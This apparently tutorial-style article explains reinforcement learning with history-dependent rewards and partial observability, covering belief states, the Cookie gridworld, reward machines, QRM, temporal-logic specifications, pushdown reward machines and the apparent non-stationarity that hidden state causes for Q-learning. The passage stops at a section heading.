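# Learning History-Dependent Rewards in Partially Observed Environments

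## What are history-dependent rewards and hidden states?

A history-dependent reward depends on earlier events as well as on the present situation and action. Suppose a robot earns a point for delivering coffee, but only if somebody asked for it beforehand. Two deliveries can look identical when the cup arrives but earn different rewards. A hidden state is a condition of the world that affects what happens next but that the robot cannot observe directly, such as the contents of a room it has not entered.

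Both ideas belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program or robot (the agent) can learn to act from experience. The agent tries actions in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Most of the theory assumes that the agent's current view of the world contains everything relevant to the next step. History-dependent rewards and hidden states both break that assumption, so an agent that faces either usually needs some form of memory.

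### Markov decision processes and Q-learning

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In the notation that Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, use for it, an MDP consists of:

- a finite set $S$ of states and a finite set $A$ of actions;
- transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
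- a reward function $r(s, a)$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less;
- a distribution $\mu$ from which the environment draws the starting state.

An episode is one run of the process, starting in a state drawn from $\mu$. At each step the agent observes the state and acts, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards, $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, and the agent aims to maximize its expected value. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward delayed by ten steps counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, also interpret the discounted sum as the total reward the agent would expect if each step had a probability $1 - \gamma$ of ending the run.

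The process is "Markov" because the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a requirement on the state, not on the world. The state has to include every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future. The same task can therefore be Markovian under one description of the state and not under another.

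A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. To compare actions, the agent can use Q-values. The Q-value of a state and an action is the expected return from taking that action in that state and following a given policy afterwards. For the best possible policy the Q-values satisfy

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

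An agent that knows $Q^*$ can act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in whatever state it finds itself.

Q-learning is a method for estimating these values without knowing $p$ or $r$. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in $s'$, it changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr].$$

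The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence. If $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and every entry starts at zero, a reward of 1 on the last step of an episode raises that step's entry to 0.5. In the next episode, the preceding step earns no reward, but its entry rises to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$. Over many episodes, the value of a distant reward spreads back to the actions that made it possible.

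Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates shrink, but not too fast. The theorem also assumes that the world is Markovian in the states the agent observes, which may not hold for the coffee robot or an agent facing a closed door.

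### Partially observed environments and belief states

Kaelbling and her co-authors begin with a robot in a large office building. It can sense only its immediate surroundings, many corridor junctions look the same, and its wheels and sensors sometimes fail. A policy that maps only the latest observation to an action would make the robot do the same thing in every place that looks the same. Choosing partly at random helps a little, because the robot then has a chance of doing the right thing in each place. To act really well, it has to remember where it has been.

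The model for such cases is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds to an MDP a set $O$ of observations and the probabilities $\omega(o \mid s)$ of receiving observation $o$ in state $s$. The state still evolves in a Markovian way, but the agent receives $o$ instead of $s$. The best action may then depend on the whole history, which is the sequence of observations and actions since the start of the episode.

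Histories grow without limit, but an agent that knows the model can compress them. The belief state $b_t(s)$ is the probability the agent should give to each state $s$, given its history up to time $t$. After action $a_t$ and observation $o_{t+1}$, the new belief is

$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto \omega(o_{t+1} \mid s') \sum_{s} p(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s).$$

The sum predicts which state the action probably led to. The factor in front gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and $\propto$ means the results are then rescaled to add up to 1.

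Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a corridor of four squares. The robot can recognise the third square, which is the goal, but the other three look identical. When it tries to move east, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves west, and it stays put if it hits a wall. At first the robot assigns probability 1/3 to each ordinary square. After one move east, but before it looks around, the probabilities for the four squares in order are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The robot then looks and does not see the goal, so the third probability drops to zero, and rescaling the rest gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. Another move east without seeing the goal gives 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The robot now has good reason to think it is in the fourth square, although it has still not observed its position.

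Once the agent has the correct belief state, knowing more of its history would not help it predict or act. We can therefore treat beliefs as the states of a fully observed MDP with the expected reward $\sum_s b(s)\, r(s,a)$, and an optimal policy for that MDP is optimal for the original problem. But updating the belief requires $p$ and $\omega$. An agent that is still learning about its environment doesn't know them, so it must find another way to decide what to remember.

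### The Cookie domain

Toro Icarte and colleagues use a small gridworld, the Cookie domain, to study this problem. A hallway joins three rooms, one orange, one green and one blue, and the agent moves one square at a time in the four compass directions. The rules are as follows:

- At the start of an episode there is no cookie anywhere.
- The orange room contains a button. Pressing it makes a cookie appear in either the green room or the blue room, with equal probability.
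- The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cookie, which it thereby eats. It may then press the button again.
- If the agent presses the button while an uneaten cookie is lying somewhere, that cookie disappears and a new one appears in a room chosen at random.
- The agent sees only what is in the place it currently occupies.

Later work changes some details. In *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020), the agent needs a separate action to eat the cookie, and eating leaves crumbs. *Learning Optimal Behavior in Environments with Non-stationary Observations* (Boone and Rens) drops the hallway and adds an action for looking around the room. In all versions, an agent outside the room with the cookie cannot see where the cookie is, or whether there is one.

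An agent that knows these rules can track its belief exactly. The table shows one episode and omits the agent's position, which the agent can see.

| What happens | No cookie | Cookie in green room | Cookie in blue room |
|---|---|---|---|
| The episode starts in the hallway | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent presses the button in the orange room | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| It returns to the hallway | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
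| It enters the green room and finds no cookie | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| It goes to the blue room, eats the cookie and earns 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the agent steps into the green room and finds it empty, it updates its beliefs with the formula. The probability of seeing an empty green room is 0 if the cookie is there and 1 if the cookie is in the blue room. Multiplying by the earlier beliefs gives 0 and 1/2, which rescale to 0 and 1, so the agent now knows that the cookie is in the blue room without having seen it. If the cookie had been in the green room, the agent would have been equally certain of its location after one look. An agent that remembers this much never has to search more than two rooms for a cookie, and searches one and a half on average.

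A memoryless agent does much worse because an empty green room looks the same to it whether or not it has pressed the button. It should go to the orange room in one case and the blue room in the other, so no single action is right in both.

### Two reasons why a reward can depend on history

The coffee robot and the cookie agent both need memory, but for different reasons. The coffee robot needs it because its task involves a sequence of events. This example comes from *Rewarding Behaviors*, a 1996 paper by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove that gave the problem its standard formulation. The robot sees the full state at every step and its actions have Markovian effects, but its reward depends on the past. A delivery counts if a request came before it, perhaps within some fixed number of steps. *Rewarding Behaviors* calls this model a decision process with non-Markovian reward. It is an MDP except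 that the reward function takes the whole sequence of states $\langle s_0, \dots, s_n \rangle$ as input, not just the last state.

Nobody can write out such a function case by case, because there are infinitely many possible sequences. Instead, one can add to the state whatever part of the past matters. The simplest coffee task needs only one extra yes-or-no variable, which records whether a request is outstanding. With that variable in the state, the reward is Markovian again and the standard methods apply. Bacchus and colleagues point out that it is often hard to find a good set of extra variables by hand, especially if the enlarged state space has to stay small. In much of the later work on history-dependent rewards, researchers try to find these variables automatically, often in the form of a small automaton known as a reward machine.

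A reward is therefore history-dependent only relative to a given description of the state. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) calls the coffee reward non-Markovian if the state records only current requests and deliveries.

In the cookie example, the reward rule is simple, but the agent cannot see everything the rule depends on. Boone and Rens first describe a version with nothing hidden. The agent can be in any of three rooms, and the cookie can be absent or in one of two rooms, which makes nine states. Eating earns 1 in the two states where the agent and the cookie share a room, and 0 in the others. This is an ordinary Markovian reward, and textbook methods solve the problem. They then hide the cookie's position, so the agent knows only which room it is in. Eating in either cookie room now sometimes earns 1 and sometimes 0. No function of the room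 and the action can reproduce these rewards, so the unchanged rule looks history-dependent to the agent.

Formally, the two reasons are arguably the same, since a forgotten coffee request is also a fact the agent does not see. In *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025) describe an agent that must fetch a key, use it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa elsewhere. The agent sees only the area it is in. They turn this task about a sequence into one with hidden state by modeling it as a POMDP whose full state is the current area plus two yes-or-no facts, whether the agent has the key and whether it has reached the toilet.

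The difference still matters in practice, because a coffee robot with a perfect memory knows whether a delivery will earn the point, while a cookie agent with a perfect memory has only even odds of guessing where the cookie is after the button press, until it first looks into a room. Hidden state can also make the next observation depend on history. In the key example, moving up from the corridor takes the agent into the locked room if it has the key and leaves it in the corridor if it does not. This dependence is one source of the apparent instability that researchers call non-stationarity.

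### Learning the reward

Bacchus and colleagues, and many later researchers, assume that the designer writes down the rule behind the reward. In reward learning, the agent must infer the rule from evidence. Q-learning doesn't require the rule when the state is Markovian, because a table of values is enough. The rule is much more useful when the reward depends on history, because the agent can use it to determine which past events to remember.

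The most direct evidence of the reward rule is the rewards themselves. Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, give the example of a treasure hunter who cannot read the instructions on a map. Finding the map, hiring a guide, collecting the treasure and selling it to a jeweller earns 10, 70, 95 and 180 in turn. An agent that finds the map, visits the jeweller and then reaches the treasure earns 10, 0 and 0. The reward for reaching the treasure depends on what the agent did before, and the agent has to work out the rule from many such comparisons. Their agent already knows how its actions move it around the world, so the reward is the only unknown. Toro Icarte and colleagues' agent doesn't know how its actions move it, but it starts with detectors for important events such as a button press.

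Sometimes the learner receives no rewards, and the evidence is human behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain human demonstrations. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that these methods usually assume people choose well but not perfectly, with the probability of a choice $c$ proportional to $\exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)])$, where $U$ is its utility. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the choices approach the optimum. A third kind of evidence is a person's judgement of behaviour they have watched or read about. For example, Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, ask people which of two behaviours they prefer and fit the weights of a reward function to the answers.

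AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, are interested in history-dependent rewards because many human wishes concern how a result came about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of wanting to keep a promise, which a sum of Markovian rewards cannot easily express unless the state already records that the promise was made. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that in some environments, no Markovian reward function can capture certain tasks, including some rankings of whole courses of behaviour.

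## How can a history-dependent reward be written as a finite machine?

A reward machine is a small automaton that runs alongside the environment. At each step it reads the events that just occurred, changes its own state and outputs a reward. Its state holds whatever part of the past affects later rewards. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. They pointed out that somebody has to program the reward function anyway, and that an agent with access to the program's structure might learn faster than one that receives only the reward values.

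### Events and machine states

The definition starts from a finite set $P$ of events that the agent can detect, such as "at the coffee machine". A labelling function

$$L : S \times A \times S \to 2^P$$

takes one step of experience (a state, an action and the next state) and returns the set of events that occurred. This set is often empty. A reward machine then has four parts:

- a finite set $U$ of machine states;
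- a start state $u_0$;
- a transition function $\delta_u(u, \sigma)$, which gives the next machine state when the machine is in state $u$ and reads the set of events $\sigma$;
- a reward function $\delta_r(u, \sigma)$, which gives the reward for that step.

Many versions also mark some machine states as final, meaning the episode ends there. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) let each machine state output a function of $(s, a, s')$ instead of a number. They need this for a simulated running robot that incurs a small penalty at every step for the force it applies to its joints. Under this broader definition, a single-state machine can express any Markovian reward.

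Someone still has to supply the labelling function, and the definition assumes that it makes no mistakes. The machines in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) don't need a labelling function. They take the environment state as input and test it against logical conditions on their transitions.

### The coffee task

OfficeWorld is a gridworld that researchers often use to test reward machines. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) describe a version with 12 by 9 cells in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. The agent sees its position and moves one cell at a time north, south, east or west. Some cells contain a coffee machine, an office, or decorations that break if the agent steps on them. The agent earns a reward of 1 for visiting a coffee machine and then the office without breaking anything.

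A machine for this task needs four states. It starts in $u_0$ (no coffee yet) and moves to $u_1$ (carrying coffee) when the agent reaches a coffee machine. From $u_1$ it moves to the accepting state $u_A$ when the agent reaches the office. If the agent breaks a decoration, the machine moves to the rejecting state $u_R$. Both $u_A$ and $u_R$ are final.

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
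|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | coffee | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | decoration | $u_R$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | anything else, or nothing | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | office | $u_A$ | 1 |
| $u_1$ | decoration | $u_R$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | anything else, or nothing | $u_1$ | 0 |

Parac and colleagues give a short example. The agent starts in cell (4,6), goes left to the coffee machine in (3,6), comes back to (4,6), and moves down twice, through (4,5), to the office in (4,4). If we include a label for the starting cell, the labelling function returns

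$$\{\},\ \{\text{coffee}\},\ \{\},\ \{\},\ \{\text{office}\}.$$

The machine stays in $u_0$ after the first label and moves to $u_1$ after the second. It stays in $u_1$ for two more labels, then ends in $u_A$. Only the last step earns a reward of 1.

Now suppose the agent skips the coffee and walks straight down from (4,6) to the office. The machine is still in $u_0$ when the agent arrives, so the reward is 0. In both cases, the agent's last step is down from (4,5) to (4,4). The reward for that step is 1 with the coffee and 0 without it, so no function of just the cell, the action and the next cell can give the right reward in both cases.

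### The product process

The reward becomes Markovian if we treat the cell and the machine state together as the state. The resulting decision process is the product process, and each of its steps works as follows:

1. The process is in a pair $\langle s, u \rangle$, and the agent chooses an action $a$ using both parts.
2. The environment moves to $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$, just as it would without the machine.
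3. The labelling function returns the events $\sigma = L(s, a, s')$.
4. The machine outputs the reward $\delta_r(u, \sigma)$ and moves to $u' = \delta_u(u, \sigma)$.
5. The next step starts from the pair $\langle s', u' \rangle$.

The transition probabilities are therefore

$$p'(\langle s', u' \rangle \mid \langle s, u \rangle, a) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s, a, s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

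and the expected reward is

$$r'(\langle s, u \rangle, a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, \delta_r(u, L(s, a, s')).$$

Neither expression refers to anything before the current pair. The two walks to the office no longer conflict, because moving down from $\langle (4,5), u_0 \rangle$ earns 0 and moving down from $\langle (4,5), u_1 \rangle$ earns 1.

The grid has 108 cells and the machine has four states, so the product has $108 \times 4 = 432$ states. The agent makes no decisions once the machine reaches $u_A$ or $u_R$, so it chooses actions in at most 216 of these states. With four actions, a Q-learning table needs 864 entries, twice as many as for the grid alone.

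Toro Icarte and colleagues note that any policy for the product earns the same expected return in the original task, so standard learning methods apply unchanged. The best action in a cell can depend on the machine state. For example, in cell (4,6), an agent with coffee should go down. The office is two steps away, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the expected return is 0.9. Without coffee, the agent should go left. It then needs four steps to finish, so the expected return is $0.9^3 = 0.729$.

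### Q-learning for reward machines

Ordinary Q-learning on the product updates one table entry per step. But an agent that has the machine's rules can also calculate what the same step would have earned in any other machine state. Q-learning for reward machines, or QRM, uses this. It keeps a separate table $Q_u$ for each machine state, and after a step from $s$ to $s'$ it updates all of them:

$$Q_u(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_u(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\delta_r(u,\sigma) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{u'}(s',a')\bigr] \quad \text{for every } u \in U,$$

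where $\sigma = L(s,a,s')$ and $u' = \delta_u(u,\sigma)$. If $u'$ is final, the term with $\gamma$ drops out.

When the agent walks to the office without coffee, the last step earns nothing, and ordinary Q-learning would learn only that this is a poor way to behave in $u_0$. QRM also computes that the same step would have earned 1 in $u_1$. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and the tables start at zero, it raises the value of moving down from (4,5) in $u_1$ to 0.5, even though the agent has never delivered a coffee. When the agent later finds a coffee machine, it has already learned something about how to reach the office. The same method works across tasks. In an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues' 2018 paper, three office tasks have machines with 4, 4 and 5 states, and every step the agent takes updates all 13 tables.

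Tabular QRM converges to an optimal policy under the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning, because the environment moves from $s$ to $s'$ with the same probability whatever the machine state, so the imagined experiences are as representative as the real one. This independence can fail when part of the environment is hidden. In the Cookie domain, an agent might find a cookie in the green room after pressing the button. If QRM applied that experience to a machine state that means "there is no cookie", it would be learning from something that cannot happen in that state. Toro Icarte and colleagues warn of this bias in *Learning Reward Machines*. With hidden state, it is also not enough for the machine to give correct rewards. The ideal is a perfect reward machine, whose state, together with the current observation and action, predicts what comes next as well as the whole history does.

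The 2020 paper compares ordinary Q-learning on the product with a method that is equivalent to QRM when both use tables. Over 60 runs with four OfficeWorld tasks in rotation, the QRM equivalent quickly learned to solve all four optimally, while ordinary Q-learning lagged far behind. The gap was smaller when the agent learned only one task.

Reusing experience helps only if the agent sometimes does by accident something that would earn a reward in another machine state. When the simulated robot had to run back and forth between two points, it often reached one while heading for the other, and by the end of training it averaged nine laps per episode. In a second task, it had to pass a chain of points and earned a large reward only at the last one. Reuse helped a little, but unreliably, because imagining other machine states did not make that reward less rare. A method that trained a separate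 skill for each transition of the machine did better. QRM also needs more computation because it makes one update per machine state at every step.

### Writing the task as a formula

Drawing a machine by hand is tedious for complicated tasks, so a designer may prefer to write a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events. In 1996, Bacchus and colleagues specified rewards using formulas about the past. Much of the later work uses linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf, whose formulas are true or false of a finite sequence of labels. Its operators include $\Box$ ("at every step from now on") and $\Diamond$ ("now or at some later step").

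*LTL and Beyond* (2019) gives a formula for the coffee task. With $c$ for coffee, $o$ for the office, $d$ for a decoration and $\mathit{final}$ for the last step of the sequence, it reads

$$\Box \neg d \;\wedge\; \Diamond (c \wedge \Diamond o) \;\wedge\; \Box\bigl(c \to \Box (o \leftrightarrow \mathit{final})\bigr).$$

The first part requires that the agent never steps on a decoration, and the second that it reaches the coffee and then the office. The third requires that, once it has reached the coffee, it is at the office at the last step and at no earlier one. The agent earns 1 whenever the sequence so far makes the formula true. In the example above, this happens only after the fifth label. If the agent kept walking, the formula would become false again because the office visit would no longer be the last step, so the agent earns the reward only once.

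A program can turn such a formula into a reward machine. It first builds a deterministic finite automaton, which is like a reward machine except that it outputs only "accept" or "reject". It then attaches the reward to every transition that enters an accepting state. If the designer writes several formulas, each with its own reward, the program runs their automata in parallel and adds the rewards. If the automata have $m_1, \dots, m_n$ states, the combined machine has at most $m_1 \times \dots \times m_n$ states.

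In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, say that the size is manageable in most cases, and that a standard algorithm can reduce any such automaton to a unique smallest form.

Formulas and machines can't always express the same conditions. LTLf cannot express that an event has occurred an even number of times, although a two-state machine can keep track of this. Brafman and colleagues therefore use LDLf, a richer logic that includes regular expressions and can describe exactly the patterns that finite automata recognise. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that reward machines, unlike ordinary linear temporal logic, cannot express conditions on infinite sequences.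 "Visit A again and again forever" is such a condition, and no finite history can show whether the agent has met it.

Recent work tries to make specifications more informative or easier to write. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces true and false with degrees of satisfaction between 0 and 1, so the agent can receive some reward for partial progress. *RM-VLM* (2026) starts from task descriptions in ordinary language.

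### Is every reward Markovian if the state includes the history?

One might object that this machinery only solves a bookkeeping problem, because if we define the state as the entire history, every reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state.

Learning is difficult when the agent keeps a separate table entry for every history. In OfficeWorld, there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible sequences of ten actions, and the number quadruples with every further step. If episodes can go on forever, the table is infinite. Each step makes the history longer, so the agent never returns to the same history within an episode. It can reuse an entry only if a later episode repeats that history exactly, so it learns almost nothing from one walk about another that differs in a single irrelevant step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives the growth in the number of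 histories as a reason to doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning.

A reward machine avoids the problem by merging histories. Two histories can share a machine state if every possible continuation earns the same rewards after either one. For the coffee task, this reduces a million histories to four groups. The objection is right about the definition, but it doesn't settle how little of the history the agent needs to remember, which Brafman and colleagues call the main question.

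### Tasks that no Markovian reward can express

If the designer keeps the state as it is, a Markov reward cannot express some tasks. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al.) proves this for tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions).

One of their examples has two states and two actions. The agent should choose a different action in each state, and either assignment is fine. The acceptable policies are therefore $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$, where $\pi_{ij}$ takes action $i$ in the first state and action $j$ in the second.

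The proof is short if we assume that every action takes the agent to the other state. Let $x_i$ be the reward for action $i$ in the first state, where the agent starts, and $y_j$ the reward for action $j$ in the second. The agent alternates between the two, so its return is

$$V_{ij} = \frac{x_i + \gamma\, y_j}{1 - \gamma^2}.$$

Therefore, $V_{12} + V_{21} = V_{11} + V_{22}$. If both acceptable policies have the highest possible value, the other two must also have it, so the reward does not rule them out.

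A small reward machine solves this problem. It stores the agent's last action and outputs a reward of 1 whenever the next action is different. The two acceptable policies then earn 1 at every step after the first, and the other two earn nothing.

Memory does not help with some of the examples. In one of these, the task requires a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains that no Markovian reward can separate two policies that differ only in that state. A history-dependent reward can't either, because the two policies produce the same histories.

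Abel and co-authors tested how often these impossible tasks arise by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a reward function if one exists and reports failure otherwise. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that Abel and co-authors do not characterise which tasks fail.

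### Counting without limit

A reward machine cannot count indefinitely because it has a finite number of states. Suppose the agent must visit A any number of times and then visit C exactly as often. If the machine has $k$ states, at least two of the counts from 0 to $k$ leave it in the same state. From then on, it gives the same rewards for the same visits to C, although the two counts require different numbers of visits. If episodes have a maximum length, a finite machine can use a separate state for each count, but the number of states it needs grows with that length.

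*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to the machine. A stack is a list of any length whose symbols the machine can read, add and remove only at the top. The next machine state and the reward can depend on the top symbol as well as on the current machine state and the events.

In one task, the agent must find treasure in a maze and return to the exit by the same path. As the agent goes in, the machine adds each move to its stack. If the agent goes up, up and right, the top symbol is "right", so its first move back must be left. The machine then removes "right", which leaves "up" on top, so the agent must go down next. No finite reward machine can check the return path for paths of every length.

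Adding a stack makes the state space large again, because each state of the product process now includes the stack's full contents. With four directions and up to ten moves, there are about 1.4 million possible stacks. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also train agents that see only the top $k$ symbols. For the maze, $k = 1$ is enough, and the agent has to distinguish only five cases: four directions and an empty stack. These agents learned to solve mazes of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells, while agents that saw the whole stack learned to solve only the 5 by 5 mazes.

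The main alternative is to give the machine counters, as Bester and colleagues did in 2024 with counting reward automata. With two or more counters, such a machine can recognise any pattern that a computer program can, so it is more powerful than a machine with one stack. But in the maze it has to encode the whole path as a number, which grows exponentially with the path's length. In Varricchione and colleagues' experiments, one agent with counters learned only the smallest maze and another learned none. Slow computation, rather than slow learning, may explain some of these failures, because updating the counters took many operations and episodes also had a real-time limit. On a task like the one with A and C, the best agent with counters did about as well as the best one with a stack.

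## Why does hidden state make the learning problem non-stationary?

An environment whose rules never change can still look unstable to a learner without memory. The same action after the same observation can give different results at different times because a condition the learner cannot see has changed. The learner's behaviour also affects how often each hidden condition occurs, so those frequencies shift as its policy improves. Researchers often call such a learning problem non-stationary, although they also use the word for environments whose rules do change.

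### The chance of finding a cookie

In the Cookie domain, the button puts a cookie in the green or the blue room at random, so an agent's chance of finding one when it enters the green room depends on what it did earlier:

| What the agent does | Chance of a cookie in the green room |
|---|---|
| It never presses the button | 0 |
| It presses the button and goes straight to the green room | 1/2 |
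| It presses the button, looks in the blue room, and goes to the green room only if the blue room is empty | 1 |

The rules are the same in all three rows. But a learner without memory has a single table entry for going from the hallway into the green room, so it averages over all these cases. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that moving between rooms is the only kind of step in this domain that isn't Markovian.

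We can calculate how the average moves. Treat the hallway as a single place, and suppose that an agent there chooses a room at random, going to the orange room with probability $x$, the green room with probability $g$ and the blue room otherwise. It always presses the button when it can and eats any cookie it finds. The green room then contains a cookie only if the agent has pressed the button since it was last in the green room, and the latest press put the cookie there. In a long episode, the first condition holds with probability $x/(x+g)$ and the second with probability 1/2, so the chance of finding a cookie is

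$$\frac{x}{2(x+g)}.$$

An agent that visits the three rooms equally often finds a cookie on a quarter of its visits to the green room. If it learns to go to the orange room half the time and to each of the others a quarter of the time, that fraction rises to a third. If it stops pressing the button, the fraction falls to 0. A learner that averages 1,000 visits to the green room under the first policy with 1,000 under the second gets an estimate of about 0.29, which is wrong for both policies.

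### What happens to Q-learning

In a fully observed MDP, the behaviour policy (the one the agent follows while it collects data) does not affect where Q-learning ends up, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, showed that hidden state removes this advantage. They studied a learner that treats its latest observation as if it were the state, and follows a fixed behaviour policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability. They assumed that the long-run frequencies of the hidden states do not depend on the starting state, and that the learning rates never increase. The table then converges with probability 1 to the solution of

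$$Q(o,a) = \sum_s P_\pi(s \mid o,a)\Bigl[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{o'} P(o' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(o',a')\Bigr].$$

Here $P_\pi(s \mid o,a)$ is the long-run probability that the hidden state is $s$ when the agent observes $o$ and takes action $a$. These weights depend on the policy $\pi$, so if the agent changes its policy, the values the table is moving towards also change.

The Cookie domain shows how badly this can go. Count each room visit as one step, let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let the agent visit the three rooms equally often. Going to the green or the blue room earns 1/4 on average, and going to the orange room earns nothing. Each visit ends back in the hallway, which always looks the same. If $V$ is the highest Q-value in the hallway, then

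$$Q(\text{green}) = Q(\text{blue}) = \tfrac14 + 0.9\,V, \qquad Q(\text{orange}) = 0.9\,V,$$

which gives 2.5 for the green and blue rooms and 2.25 for the orange room. According to the table, the agent should never press the button. If it takes this advice, it finds at most one more cookie. The estimate of 1/4 was accurate for the policy that produced the data, but acting on it makes it false.

Other mixes of the three rooms don't fix this. Pressing the button earns no immediate reward, and the hallway looks the same afterwards, so the button can never get a higher value than a room that sometimes contains a cookie. Singh and his co-authors describe the same weakness in TD(0), a related method for evaluating a fixed policy. If two observations both lead to a third with no immediate reward, TD(0) gives them the same value, even if only one of them reliably leads to a reward one step later.

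*Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) reports that some memoryless methods, especially sarsa(λ), do much better than Q-learning in practice. Sarsa(λ) passes credit back over several steps at once. The paper also cites a proof that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

Even the best memoryless policy can be poor. In the simplified Cookie domain, the best random memoryless policy goes to the orange room about 41% of the time and finds one cookie every 5.8 room visits. An agent with memory needs 2.5 visits per cookie on average, one to press the button and 1.5 to search.

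Singh and colleagues use an even simpler example to show that the loss has no upper limit. Two hidden states look identical. In one of them, action A earns $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, where action B earns $R$ and moves it back. The wrong action costs $R$ and leaves the agent where it is. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are as follows:

| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| See the hidden state and always choose correctly | 10 |
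| Alternate between A and B | at least 8 |
| Choose at random at every step | 0 on average |
| Always choose the same action | at most −8 |

All of these figures are proportional to $R$, so the gap between the first and last rows can be arbitrarily large. Choosing at random is much better than always taking the same action, which is why Singh et al. recommend that memoryless learners consider random policies. Alternating is better still, but it requires the agent to remember its last action.

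A common compromise is to use the last few observations as the state. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) cites a proof that Q-learning converges in this case too. The learned policy is nearly optimal if the filter is stable, which roughly means that the correct belief state gradually stops depending on the initial belief. A short window is enough for a cookie agent that goes straight from the button to the cookie rooms. If the agent lingers in the hallway, the button press drops out of the window and is hidden from the agent's state again.

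### When the rules really change

In all of these examples, the transition probabilities of the full state stay the same forever. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments*, describe a different case, in which the dynamics switch at times $T_0, T_1, T_2, \dots$ that the agent does not know:

$$p(s' \mid s, a, t) = p_{k(t)}(s' \mid s, a),$$

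where $k(t)$ is the number of switch times earlier than $t$. The rules $p_0$ apply until the first switch, $p_1$ until the second, and so on. The reward function can switch in the same way. An agent that sees the full state and remembers everything still has to relearn after such a switch, because its old data describe rules that no longer hold.

It can be hard to tell from the data which of the two problems an agent has. Duan and his co-authors detect switches by training a classifier to distinguish the rewards in two adjacent stretches of time. If the classifier does well enough, they infer that the environment has changed. This inference assumes a fixed policy. A cookie agent that has just learned to press the button also starts to earn different rewards, so the test could raise a false alarm.

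### Treating the current regime as a hidden state

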